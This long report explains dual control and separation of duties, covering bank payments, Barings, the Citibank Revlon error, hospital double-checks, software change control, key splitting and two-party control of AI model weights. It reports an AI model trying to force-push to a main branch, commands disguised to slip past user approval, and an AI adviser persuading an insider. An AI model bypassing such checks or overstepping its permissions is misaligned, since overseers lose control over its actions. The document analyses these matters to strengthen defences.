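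The checker opens the entry from a queue and compares it with the customer's instruction. He can release the payment or send it back, but he should not be able to correct and release it himself, because nobody else would have checked his changes. For very large sums, a bank may add a third person. Afterwards, someone who neither entered nor approved the payment compares the bank's ledger with its account statements and investigates anything that appears in only one of them.

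The checker can verify a payment in two ways. He can compare the maker's entry on his screen with the instruction, though at the end of a long day he may mistake $40 million for $4 million. Or the system can hide the amount and account number, make him type them in from the instruction, and hold the payment if his entries differ from the maker's. Retyping catches most typing errors but not a forged instruction, because both clerks will accurately copy the fraudster's account number.

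### Custody, authorization and records

Maker-checker covers a single payment. Banks also divide duties across the whole business, and the Minneapolis Fed's *Internal Controls* (2012) names three that different people should perform: keeping custody of assets, authorizing transactions, and recording them. Each combination of these duties in one person makes a different fraud possible.

A cashier who looks after the vault and keeps the books can take $5,000 and lower the recorded balance by $5,000, so the next count matches. If a colleague keeps the books, the count will be $5,000 less than the recorded balance.

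A loan officer who can both approve loans and pay out cash can lend to a borrower who does not exist and keep the money. *Governance*, a guide from the US credit union regulator NCUA, therefore recommends that one person approve a loan and another pay it out.

Letting one person both authorize transactions and keep the records is dangerous even if that person has no access to cash. The loan officer could approve a loan to a friend and, when the friend stops paying, record the missing instalments as received. The NCUA would keep him out of any system in which he could change loan payments, and off the collections team, whose members are likely to be the first to learn that a borrower cannot be found.

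The same reasoning applies to buying supplies. *Segregation of duties*, from New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, says that staff who create supplier records should not process invoices, since they could invent a supplier and pay it. Among the risks of not separating these duties, it also lists honest employees falling for spoofing, meaning messages that only appear to come from a trusted source. If one clerk can both change a supplier's bank details and pay its invoices, a fraudster has to fool only her. Splitting the tasks means he has to fool two people, although that may take no extra work if the first clerk forwards his email to the second.

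Dual control assumes that the staff are not colluding and that there are enough of them to divide the duties. In a small bank, one officer may do several jobs. The Minneapolis Fed suggests that such banks have another person spot-check entries and reports. It also warns that managers who have worked together for years tend to trust one another to have done the work properly.

### One man in both offices at Barings

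Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 because of trading in Singapore. Nick Leeson was general manager and head trader of its futures subsidiary there. He also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for his trades.

His authorized business was arbitrage between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which should carry little risk because the trader buys on one exchange and sells on the other. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), he instead made large unauthorized bets on Japanese shares and government bonds, and put the losses in secret accounts. Kenneth Clarke, the British finance minister, gave Parliament the official inquiry's figures (Hansard, 1995). The cumulative loss was more than £20 million at the end of 1993, more than £200 million a year later, and £827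 million after the collapse. The cost of closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. The group's recorded capital was about £350 million.

Barings let Leeson run the back office for his own trades in Singapore, so he had no second person to get past. Someone else running it would have had to match his trades against the exchanges' records, and should have noticed purchases with no corresponding sale.

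Barings knew about Leeson's dual role. Clarke said that its internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up the back office, and that the bank failed to act. The audit itself seems to have been less firm. The Independent's *Dutch clinch Barings deal* reports that the auditors called the dual role a "significant general risk" but also said that the general manager must remain active in both roles because the back office had so few experienced staff. They also worried about what would happen to profits if a competitor hired him.

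Barings' head office in London could still have acted as a second check, because Leeson needed its money to cover his losses. But it sent the funds without verifying his requests or comparing them with any known trading position. Managers generally believed they were lending to clients, and did not ask why the loans exceeded £300 million when the clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral. A report covered by The Independent concluded that Barings could probably have averted collapse as late as January 1995, above all by investigating the funding requests that began the previous June.

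### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

Citibank, unlike Barings, had separated the duties and added a third person. It administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, a few lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares of a newer one. Revlon owed those lenders interest up to that day, and for convenience it decided to pay interest to all the others too.

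The Second Circuit's ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), which takes its facts almost word for word from the trial judge's findings, explains why such a simple job was awkward. The easiest way to do it in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, and perhaps the only way, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the entire loan. Staff would direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account", so that only the interest would leave the bank. They could then rebuild the loan without the departing lenders.

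The team heard about the job around 4 p.m. and got the instruction to proceed at 4:54. Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to review the transaction. The maker, who worked for the contractor Wipro, entered the payment. The checker was a Wipro team manager who had told him to start on it. A senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval.

By default, Flexcube sent money to outside parties. To keep the principal in the bank, the maker had to override this by entering the wash account in three fields, but he entered it only in the one for principal. All three people believed this was enough, so none of them caught the error, and Citibank wired the full principal to the lenders out of its own funds. It discovered the mistake the next day.

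Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others refused to give back more than $500 million. A trial judge ruled in 2021 that they could keep the money. The Second Circuit overturned that ruling in September 2022, and Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* records settlements with the ten remaining lenders that December.

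One of the Second Circuit's reasons was that the recipients had notice of the mistake. The loan was not due for three years, and Revlon seemed so insolvent that shares in the loan were trading at 20 to 30 percent of face value, so a sudden full repayment was implausible to anyone who thought about Revlon's finances. The three approvers had no reason to think about them because they believed Revlon was not repaying the loan.

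Nobody had deceived the team, but someone who wanted the money to leave the bank could have obtained the same three approvals by teaching them the wrong setting a month earlier, without mentioning Revlon.

### What observers saw on hospital wards

One bad payment is weak evidence of how often checkers catch mistakes, because the payments they stop rarely reach a court. The celebrated refusals of naval officers are a similarly incomplete record. Evidence from hospitals is more complete, because researchers have watched nurses check medicines on ordinary days, whether or not anything went wrong.

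Suppose a doctor orders 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram for a child who weighs 12 kilograms. The nurse misreads the weight as 21, prepares 315 milligrams instead of 180, and asks a colleague, "315 for the boy in bed four, all right?" If the colleague looks at the syringe and agrees that it holds 315, researchers call that a primed check, because the nurse has given him information that may influence his answer. In an independent check, he would read the order and the weight himself, calculate the dose, and only then compare it with hers.

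*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. Observers recorded how nurses did each check. A reviewer who did not know whether anyone had checked a dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to look for errors.

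Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made a primed check on 3,296 of them (92.5 percent) and an independent check on 36 (1 percent). The other 231 had an incomplete check or none. A manager who counted completed checks of either kind would have found 93.5 percent compliance.

For these doses, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant association between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double check, but the confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. They found a similar result for the potential severity of errors. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

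This is good evidence that primed checking achieved little in that hospital, but 36 independent checks are far too few to show whether independent checking works. Patient Safety Solutions also objects, in *More Caution on Double Checks* (2020), that the hospital was unusual in requiring checks for more than two thirds of all doses, which probably made them perfunctory.

When a check was optional, nurses had 416 of 1,577 doses checked, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those doses. This result is harder to interpret. The nurses who asked for a check may have been more careful, or colleagues may check more closely when a nurse has a reason for asking, which would be an argument for requiring fewer checks.

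Earlier research does not settle whether double-checking reduces medication errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2020) reviewed thirteen studies and rated three as good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the thirteen measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per thousand medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, but its researchers thought the difference might not matter clinically.

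Nurses have understandable reasons for priming one another. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observation and interview study in children's units, describes primed checking as a way to satisfy a rule that two nurses must sign, and calls the process "performative at best". The units were short of staff and time. One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists similar obstacles, including interruptions, crowded rooms and the belief that the check is unnecessary. Even in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with deliberately planted hazards, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check.

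A 2018 randomized trial by Douglass and colleagues was more encouraging. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the researchers planted errors in exercises with a simulated emergency patient. Under single-checking, 9 percent of nurses noticed a wrong dose for the patient's weight, compared with 33 percent under double-checking. For a wrong vial, the figures were 54 and 100 percent.

Those gains are larger than two independent checks would be expected to produce. If two nurses check independently and each has a 9 percent chance of noticing the wrong dose, at least one of them will notice it about 17 percent of the time. One trial cannot show that the difference is real, but the researchers saw a possible reason for it. Nurses working in pairs who were confused by the order always raised it with their partner, whereas those checking alone often dismissed their doubts. But some second nurses,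 who tended to be older and more experienced, talked their partner out of acting on an error she had rightly questioned.

So talking helps a nurse who is unsure and willing to admit it. It would probably help much less with a colleague who has been deceived or persuaded, because she may have no doubts to raise.

### Working out the answer again

A colleague checking a child's medication can catch a wrong dose only by recalculating it from the child's weight. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American organization, recommends such independent checks only for selected high-risk cases because they take so long.

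Repeating the work independently does not catch a mistake that both people make. If Citibank's checker had entered the Revlon transaction without seeing the maker's version, he would probably have filled in the same single field, and the two entries would have matched. To catch an error that comes from a shared belief, the second person needs a different method or a different source of facts. Hospitals use a different method when they scan barcodes to confirm the patient and the drug, because the nurse's expectations do not affect the scan.

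At Citibank, a second checker using a different method could simply have compared the money Revlon had sent, which covered only the interest, with the total about to leave the bank. That comparison would have shown a gap of roughly $894 million and required no knowledge of how Flexcube worked.

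## Change control and split access in computer systems

A company can automate a two-person rule, just as Citibank could have automated the comparison it needed. For example, the manufacturer's server can block copying of a design file until two people have approved. But the block is only a few lines of code, and an engineer who can change that code without a second person can bypass the rule. A company that enforces approvals with software therefore also needs change control, a set of rules about who may alter the software and how.

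### One change from proposal to release

Suppose the engineer proposes a change to the server's copying program. She describes it as a fix for slow transfers, and most of it is, but one line lets anyone in a group called "maintenance" copy files without a second approval. Somebody may have persuaded her to add that line, or she may have pasted it from a message that seemed to come from a supplier.

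She works on her own copy of the code. The official version is on a protected branch, which nobody can write to directly. A version control system records who proposed each change, when, and what it altered. The record cannot stop a bad change, but it makes it hard for her to alter the program quietly and deny it later. The system must also prevent her from erasing the record. In git, a widely used version control system, a force push can replace the official history with a different one, so the system has to block force pushes to protected branches. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had on very rare occasions tried to force-push to a repository's main branch.

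Next, a colleague reviews the change. His screen marks the lines that changed, so he can see the maintenance line, perhaps among forty others. He has also read her description of the change, which makes this a primed check like those on the hospital wards. Automated tests help because her description does not influence them. A test that tries to copy a file with a single approval, once as a member of each group, would fail and block the change. She could delete the test, but he would see the deletion.

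A reviewer's approval must apply to exactly the code they saw. Otherwise a developer could show them a harmless version and add a malicious line afterwards. To prevent this, the system computes a hash of the code, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character. The reviewer signs the hash with a private key that only they should hold. If the developer then edits the code, its new hash won't match the signed one, and the developer needs a new approval.

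A build then turns the reviewed code into a program the server can run, which hardly anyone can check by eye. If the engineer built the program on her laptop, she could get clean code approved and then build from different code. An automated build service therefore fetches the approved code, builds it on a machine she cannot log in to, and signs a record of the version it used. Before release, the server checks that record and rejects any program that does not match it, so nobody can swap the program after the build.

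None of these later steps repeats the colleague's review. If he missed the maintenance line, the build service will still build the change and the server will accept it, with valid signatures at every step.

### What NIST and SLSA require

NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, applies separation of duties and dual authorization to software changes too. Under AC-5, the engineer should not also administer the repository or audit its logs. AC-3(2) might require two people to approve the export of a signing key, and CM-5(4) might require two to approve her change to the copying program. Each organization decides which commands and components these rules cover, so one can comply while requiring far fewer second approvals than another.

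Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a community specification that lets software producers show customers how they made a program. Version 1.2 (SLSA, 2025), released in November 2025, introduced a Source Track with four levels for the writing, review and management of code. Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 adds a lasting history and tamper-resistant evidence of who changed what. Level 3 adds technical enforcement of the organization's own rules, and only Level 4 requires a second person.

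At that level, SLSA's *Source* requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change before it enters a protected branch. They can be the author and one reviewer if the author is trusted, such as a company's own engineer, or two reviewers if an outsider wrote the code.

Several of SLSA's detailed requirements address ways to bypass review. Approval must cover the final version of a change. Approval for one branch does not carry over to another, so an engineer cannot get a change approved for a test system and then move it into the product. Reviewers must also be able to see clearly what accepting the change would do. The system must display differences in plain text in readable form, but SLSA only recommends this for images and compiled files, so a malicious change may be easier to hide in them. SLSA also only recommends that reviewers look at security, so an approval is valid even if the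 reviewer did not.

A trusted person must be human, so an AI reviewer cannot supply either of the two approvals. But an organization can permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review. SLSA defines this as automation whose identity and code no single person can influence, and gives Dependabot, which proposes updates to outside software, as an example. Whether a language model could qualify is debatable, because an engineer who cannot change the model's code may still be able to influence its behaviour through what she writes to it.

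An administrator might switch off the review requirement, add the maintenance line and switch the requirement back on. SLSA addresses this by tracking how long each control has been in continuous use. If the requirement is switched off, the count restarts, and the organization can claim two-person review only from the date it was switched back on. This helps expose the administrator afterwards but does not stop him. SLSA is stricter about removing content from the history, which it allows only for legal or privacy reasons. It recommends that an administrator need at least one other trusted person to remove anything.

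### Splitting a key among several people

In each of these systems a computer counts the approvals, and whoever controls the computer may be able to make it miscount. For a secret such as the key that signs releases, the company can also enforce a threshold with cryptography, by splitting the key among several people so that nobody can use it until enough of them contribute.

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a scheme for splitting a secret among custodians. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0, and each custodian gets a different point on the line.

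Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, in this case 3, so the line is

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

The custodians receive these shares:

- The first gets f(1) = 10.
- The second gets f(2) = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2.
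- The third gets f(3) = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5.

If the first two custodians cooperate, they see the value go from 10 to 2 in one step. That change of −8 equals 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3, and one step back from 10 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The first and third custodians see a change of −5 over two steps. That equals 6 modulo 11, so they get the same slope and secret. The second and third get a slope of 5 − 2 = 3, and two steps back from 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which equals 7 modulo 11.

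The first custodian knows only that the line has the value 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 4, the slope would be 6, and if it were 0, the slope would be 10. Each possible secret from 0 to 10 corresponds to exactly one slope, and the slope was chosen at random, so she learns nothing about the secret from her share. Real schemes use a very large prime number instead of 11, so that nobody can find the key by trying every possibility. For a k-of-n threshold, the scheme replaces the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine.

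An administrator can switch off a review rule, but he cannot recover a secret from one share if the secret-sharing scheme requires two. However, recovering the secret proves only that somebody used two shares. One person might have used both after stealing a colleague's share or agreeing to look after it during the colleague's holiday. Or the same forged court order might have convinced two custodians to use their own shares. The scheme also cannot detect whether a custodian understood the request, because the shares produce the same secret either way.

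Shamir's scheme also does not tie the secret to a particular request. If two custodians rebuild a key to sign Tuesday's release, whoever controls the computer they use can keep a copy and sign anything with it on Wednesday. The basic scheme cannot detect a false share either. Suppose the second custodian submits 3 instead of his true share, 2, and combining it with the first custodian's share gives 6. The second custodian knows that he added 1 to his share and can work out that the true secret is 7, while the first has only the wrong number.

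Threshold signatures keep anyone from copying the full signing key during signing, because the key is never reassembled. Each custodian uses a share of the key to compute part of the signature on a specific message, and the parts combine into a complete signature. Each release therefore needs two custodians, although they may not read it any more carefully than the last one.

### Two-party control of AI model weights

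An AI model's weights are the numbers that its training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines, without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) argued that advanced AI systems needed two-party control. No one would have permanent access to critical environments, and an employee who needed access would ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic wanted this to apply to every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying such models. It was still implementing the controls itself when the paper was published.

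By May 2025, Anthropic had automated its process for granting access to model weights. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification, and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

The physical key stops an attacker who has only stolen the employee's password. The justification gives the second person something to check, and it makes the employee put her reason into words, like the "prescript" that Saltzer and Schroeder described. If an attacker has taken over her whole account, the second person can still refuse. Because access expires, someone who takes over the account next month cannot use the access granted this month.

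Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though it called this control preliminary in 2025. If the weights fill two terabytes and the limit is ten megabytes a second, copying them out would take more than two days. That may be longer than the permission lasts, and it gives security staff time to notice. The limit would slow the copying even if someone had deceived both the employee and her approver.

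Two-party control is easier to defend as protection against a stolen account than against a manipulated insider. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the security standard that these measures were meant to meet, did not cover "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defined them by access rather than skill, as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, so the term includes ordinary engineers who can make such a request. The people who would use two-party control to reach the weights therefore fell outside the standard. A second approval may still stop some of them, but Anthropic did not claim that it was enough.

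In its policy history, Anthropic (2026) explains that until May 2025 it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It widened the exclusion that month, when it also activated the standard. When it announced the protections, Anthropic said it would keep working on more sophisticated insider threats.

The company also tightened change control for code repositories containing model weights and security infrastructure. It required extra reviews for some changes, made cryptographic signatures mandatory and gave particular teams responsibility for critical code. Claude helped review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files, and check minor updates to changes that had already passed review. A minor update after approval is a good place for the engineer to hide her maintenance line, so the protection depends heavily on how reliable the AI reviewer is and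 whether a person also checks the update.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that people reviewed most of the important code for model development and infrastructure, but only some research code, before it entered shared codebases. A Claude model also looked for security flaws and for differences between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects.

In the same report, Anthropic acknowledged that human approval can be weak. Claude Code, its programming tool, usually asks the user before running a command that is not on the user's approved list. Anthropic found that this check seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thought this was probably because users almost never saw a malicious command and had become less cautious. Bank checkers who see correct payments all day have the same problem. Most Claude Code users also let the tool make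 code changes without asking.

### Current commitments and what outsiders can check

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective July) commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, although the specific measures may change. The February risk report listed approval by a second employee among the controls on access to model weights. Sophisticated insiders were still out of scope, because defending against them would take more investment in security than Anthropic had yet made.

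The policy makes more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, developers should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. The controls would probably have to bind everyone, including the chief executive. American nuclear procedures do not go that far, because they let the president act alone. Anthropic separates these recommendations from its own plans and says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

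For some of the most dangerous capabilities, the policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". RAND, an American research organization, published five security levels for model weights in 2024, ranked by the attackers they should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals making opportunistic attempts, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-level attackers, and SL5 their highest-priority operations. A company that requires a second approver could still be far from SL4.

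Most of the public information about Anthropic's controls comes from Anthropic. The company holds security certifications that required outside audits, and it reported in 2025 that auditors of its initial ASL-3 design had suggested important improvements. It also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as remaining work. These disclosures are better evidence than a promise, but outsiders cannot tell from them how often the second employee refuses a request or whether that employee reads the justification.

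The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three offer Claude through their cloud services, and Anthropic's second approver has no say over what an Amazon employee does in an Amazon data centre. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including multi-party code review and protection against insiders, but outsiders would need an independent inspection of the partners' systems to know whether those controls are good enough.

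People can also misuse a model without accessing its weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. The access lasted several weeks and for about two of them included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with nothing blocking dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, so a rule about who may access them would not have prevented this.

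In its safety roadmap, updated in October 2026, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It has redacted parts of the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason, but the redactions make its progress harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic also wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027. AI systems would search these records for worrying behaviour by employees and other AI systems. The search might find an engineer whose colleagues had approved every request because each one looked reasonable.

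## Programmes that look for compromised insiders

Insider threat programmes monitor the people who approve requests rather than the requests themselves. They try to notice when an approver's circumstances or behaviour have changed, and to take him off approvals before the next request arrives. If the head of the design office has run into debt, or someone has started threatening him, the requests he approves may still look ordinary, so a colleague who checks them may not notice that anything is wrong.

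### Vetting, watching and removal

The US military's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who could damage or misuse nuclear weapons, such as missile crews and the staff who distribute sealed authenticators, but not the cooks and clerks who support them. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended in 2022) sets out the rules.

Before a lieutenant joins a Minuteman crew, a certifying official reads the results of his background investigation and his personnel file, then interviews him. Medical staff review his health records, and he takes a drug test. If his investigation is not finished, the official may give him an interim certification, but his partner on any two-person team must then have full certification.

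Once the lieutenant is certified, continuing evaluation begins. The official must observe him often, and a new investigation follows every five years. The lieutenant must report anything about himself or his colleagues that might make them unreliable. The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) noted that the department was revising its rules to put more emphasis on peer reporting. People in certain command and control posts also face random polygraph tests.

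If something worries the official, he can suspend the lieutenant at once, for up to three months at a time and a year in all. Permanent removal requires a review by a second official. This makes it easy to act on a weak suspicion without ending someone's career.

A broader programme covers classified information. President Obama issued Executive Order 13587 in October 2011 in response to the previous year's WikiLeaks disclosures, according to the government memo *Near-term Measures to Reduce the Risk of High-Impact Unauthorized Disclosures*. The order requires every federal agency that operates or uses classified networks to run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats. A national policy with minimum standards followed in November 2012. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) includes both the order and the policy.

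The policy adds software that records what people do on classified networks and flags unusual behaviour, such as when an analyst who normally opens twenty files a day copies two thousand. Programme staff can then look at her foreign travel, finances, disciplinary record and any polygraph results. Each office may hold one unremarkable fact about her, so the policy requires agencies to bring the facts together. If the combined facts look suspicious, the staff refer her case to counterintelligence, the inspector general or the police. Every employee with a clearance also gets yearly training in how adversaries recruit insiders and how to report a colleague.

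The policy does not count the president or vice president as employees. The launch procedure has the same gap at the top.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an organization has 10,000 staff and five of them are compromised. Its programme flags 90 percent of compromised employees and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

- True alarms: 0.90 × 5 = 4.5
- False alarms: 0.01 × 9,995 ≈ 100

The alarm therefore flags about 104 people, of whom only four or five are compromised. A flagged employee has roughly a 4 percent chance of being compromised. That is 86 times the chance for an employee picked at random, so the alarm is worth following up. But firing everyone it flagged would remove about 22 honest people for each compromised one.

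Catching more of the compromised insiders hardly changes this. Catching all five would add half a true alarm on average and leave the hundred false ones. For half the alarms to be true, the programme would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,200 honest employees.

A second stage, in which an investigator reviews everyone flagged, helps more. If the investigator recognizes 90 percent of the compromised people and clears 95 percent of the honest ones, about four compromised people and five honest ones remain flagged. However, the investigator needs evidence that the software did not use. If the software flags accountants for working at night, and the investigator also finds night work suspicious, he will clear hardly any of them.

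False alarms also wear down the people who answer them. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a 2012 break-in at Y-12, a Tennessee site that stores enough weapons-grade uranium for thousands of bombs. A new detection system set off ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check them had been broken for months. An 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences. Guards inside the building heard them hammering on the wall before dawn and assumed it was construction work. Although these alarms came from fences, a security office that gets a hundred false reports about colleagues could easily start dismissing real ones too.

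Base rates also affect how to read studies of past offenders. Bunn and Sagan cite one study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, in which 97 percent had worried supervisors or coworkers beforehand. Because the study started from saboteurs, it doesn't show how many employees worry their colleagues but never do any harm. If one in ten honest employees does so at some point, an organization of 10,000 with five saboteurs would also have about a thousand honest employees who had worried a colleague.

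### Warnings that led nowhere

In the best-known failures, though, people had warnings much stronger than a statistical flag and did little with them.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, alone prepared and posted the anthrax letters that killed five people and sickened 17 in 2001, according to CBS News. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so there was no trial. In 2011, a panel working under a federal judge's order reported that his decades of mental problems should have kept him from getting a security clearance or working with dangerous pathogens (Reynolds, 2011, *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*). Ivins had not disclosed his illness on medical forms, and officials did not follow up on his troubling behaviour, according to The Washington Times (2011). But the panel found that his medical record contained the disqualifying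 information, in a passage quoted by Good Morning America. Comparing the forms with the record would have revealed the problem without a more sophisticated detection method.

The case against Ivins is open to question. Arab News reported that the chair of a National Research Council committee said the scientific evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions but "not as definitive as stated". A commentary in The Hospitalist objected that most of the panel's behavioural experts were not board-certified forensic psychiatrists, and raised the concern that Ivins's distasteful traits would convince readers of his guilt. These doubts matter less for vetting because, if the panel read his medical record correctly, he should not have had a clearance whether or not he sent the letters.

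Nidal Hasan, the Army psychiatrist who shot thirteen people dead at Fort Hood in 2009, had shown warning signs openly. Bunn and Sagan, who draw on Amy Zegart's study of the attack, report that he had justified suicide bombing to colleagues and supervisors for years. Removing an officer was slow and unpleasant, and his superiors at Walter Reed, the Army hospital, knew he would soon be another unit's responsibility. Some feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for his opinions would look like discrimination. The Army destroyed detailed local files when someone moved, and the surviving evaluations were all positive.

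Two FBI-led task forces, in San Diego and Washington, also knew that Hasan was emailing a foreign terrorist, but each thought the other was monitoring the emails. The crews at Minot had relied on one another in the same way.

Peer reporting failed with Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and was later accused of involvement with al-Qaeda. He called non-Muslim coworkers infidels and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required them to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of them did.

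Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, worked in counterintelligence, so he could search the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. He also avoided transfers within the bureau that would have required a polygraph test. A test might not have caught him, since the spy Aldrich Ames passed his.

### Ten warnings for managers

Bunn and Sagan draw ten lessons from cases like these. Managers should not assume that serious insider threats arise only in other organizations, that background checks solve the problem, that people will interpret warning signs correctly, that insiders never conspire, that staff follow the rules, or that only malicious insiders matter. They should not rely on any single protection, ignore morale and culture, or forget that insiders know the security measures. They should also prepare for prevention to fail.

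The warning about rules also applies to insider programmes. Before 2004, the company that guarded Y-12 told its officers up to three weeks in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. Guards also disabled the sensors that recorded whether they had been shot. The force scored "outstanding" and earned $2.2 million in bonuses. Executive Order 13587 provides for both self-assessments and independent assessments of agencies' insider programmes. Given what happened at Y-12, the independent ones deserve more weight.

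Disgruntlement may be the easiest of these problems to reduce. In the sabotage study, 92 percent of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or a demotion. Since most people who lose a promotion sabotage nothing, employers would do better to treat everyone decently than to use such events to pick out suspects. Bunn and Sagan recommend setting up complaint procedures that lead to action, giving credit for good work, and dealing with bullying bosses. These measures cost little and produce no false alarms.

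### An approver who has been persuaded

Now suppose a trusted adviser has spent months convincing the head of the design office that the design poses a hidden danger to the public. The head approves the engineer's copy because he thinks it will save lives.

He would probably pass the military's checks. Certifying officials in the Personnel Reliability Program weigh nine factors: personal conduct, mental disorders, money, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment, security violations and misuse of computers. His credit report and drug test would look the same as last year's. If a polygraph examiner asked whether he was working for a foreign power, he could truthfully say no. Monitoring software would show him approving requests, which is his job.

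An AI adviser would be even harder to spot. The national standards direct agencies to collect information on foreign contacts, travel and finances, and a conversation with an AI system at work might not appear in any of it. But the conversation, unlike one held in person, may leave a complete transcript on the employer's network. An investigator with a reason to look could then read the arguments that changed the insider's mind.

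American policy covers manipulated insiders on paper, because it defines an insider threat as someone who may do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". Bunn and Sagan criticize the International Atomic Energy Agency for including malice in its definitions, and argue that loyalty screening will miss people who act on "a distorted vision of the public good". Their main example is Ivins, who they think wanted to revive interest in anthrax research and may not have meant to hurt anyone. He is a doubtful example, because the 2011 panel thought he wanted revenge. They also mention Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the control system of the Ignalina nuclear plant to show that it needed better security. In their account, no adviser persuaded either man to act, so the cases are only indirect evidence about persuasion.

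It would help the programme if the head of the design office argued openly for his new belief, as Hasan and Mobley did for theirs, because colleagues could then notice the change. A certifying official must also remove anyone whose reliability he no longer has confidence in, even if none of the other factors applies. Software can flag an unusual act, such as the engineer copying a file that has nothing to do with her work, whether somebody paid her or convinced her. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of research for the Defense Department and others, argues for attention to human factors as well as technology. That seems right here, since a change of belief is more likely to show up in conversation than in an access log.

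These programmes might catch a persuaded insider who campaigns or breaks his routine, but they are much less likely to catch one who quietly approves a plausible request.

An indicator that looked directly for changed beliefs, such as sincere moral objections, would flag both employees who had been manipulated into thinking their agency was hiding a danger and employees who were right about it. An agency with something to hide would have a motive to call them all manipulated. Executive Order 13587 also bars its programmes from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect.

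### The cost to trust and privacy

People in the Personnel Reliability Program must let officials review their medical, mental health, police and credit records, including records of what they do off duty. Under the national standards, programme staff can also get payroll files and print logs, and cleared employees sign a statement that their activity on agency networks could be used against them in court. Agencies must restrict who sees this material and consult privacy officials, which limits misuse but does not make the monitoring less thorough.

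Most people would probably accept that trade-off for nuclear weapons. It is harder to justify for every engineer at a manufacturer, especially when nearly all the people such a programme flags are innocent.

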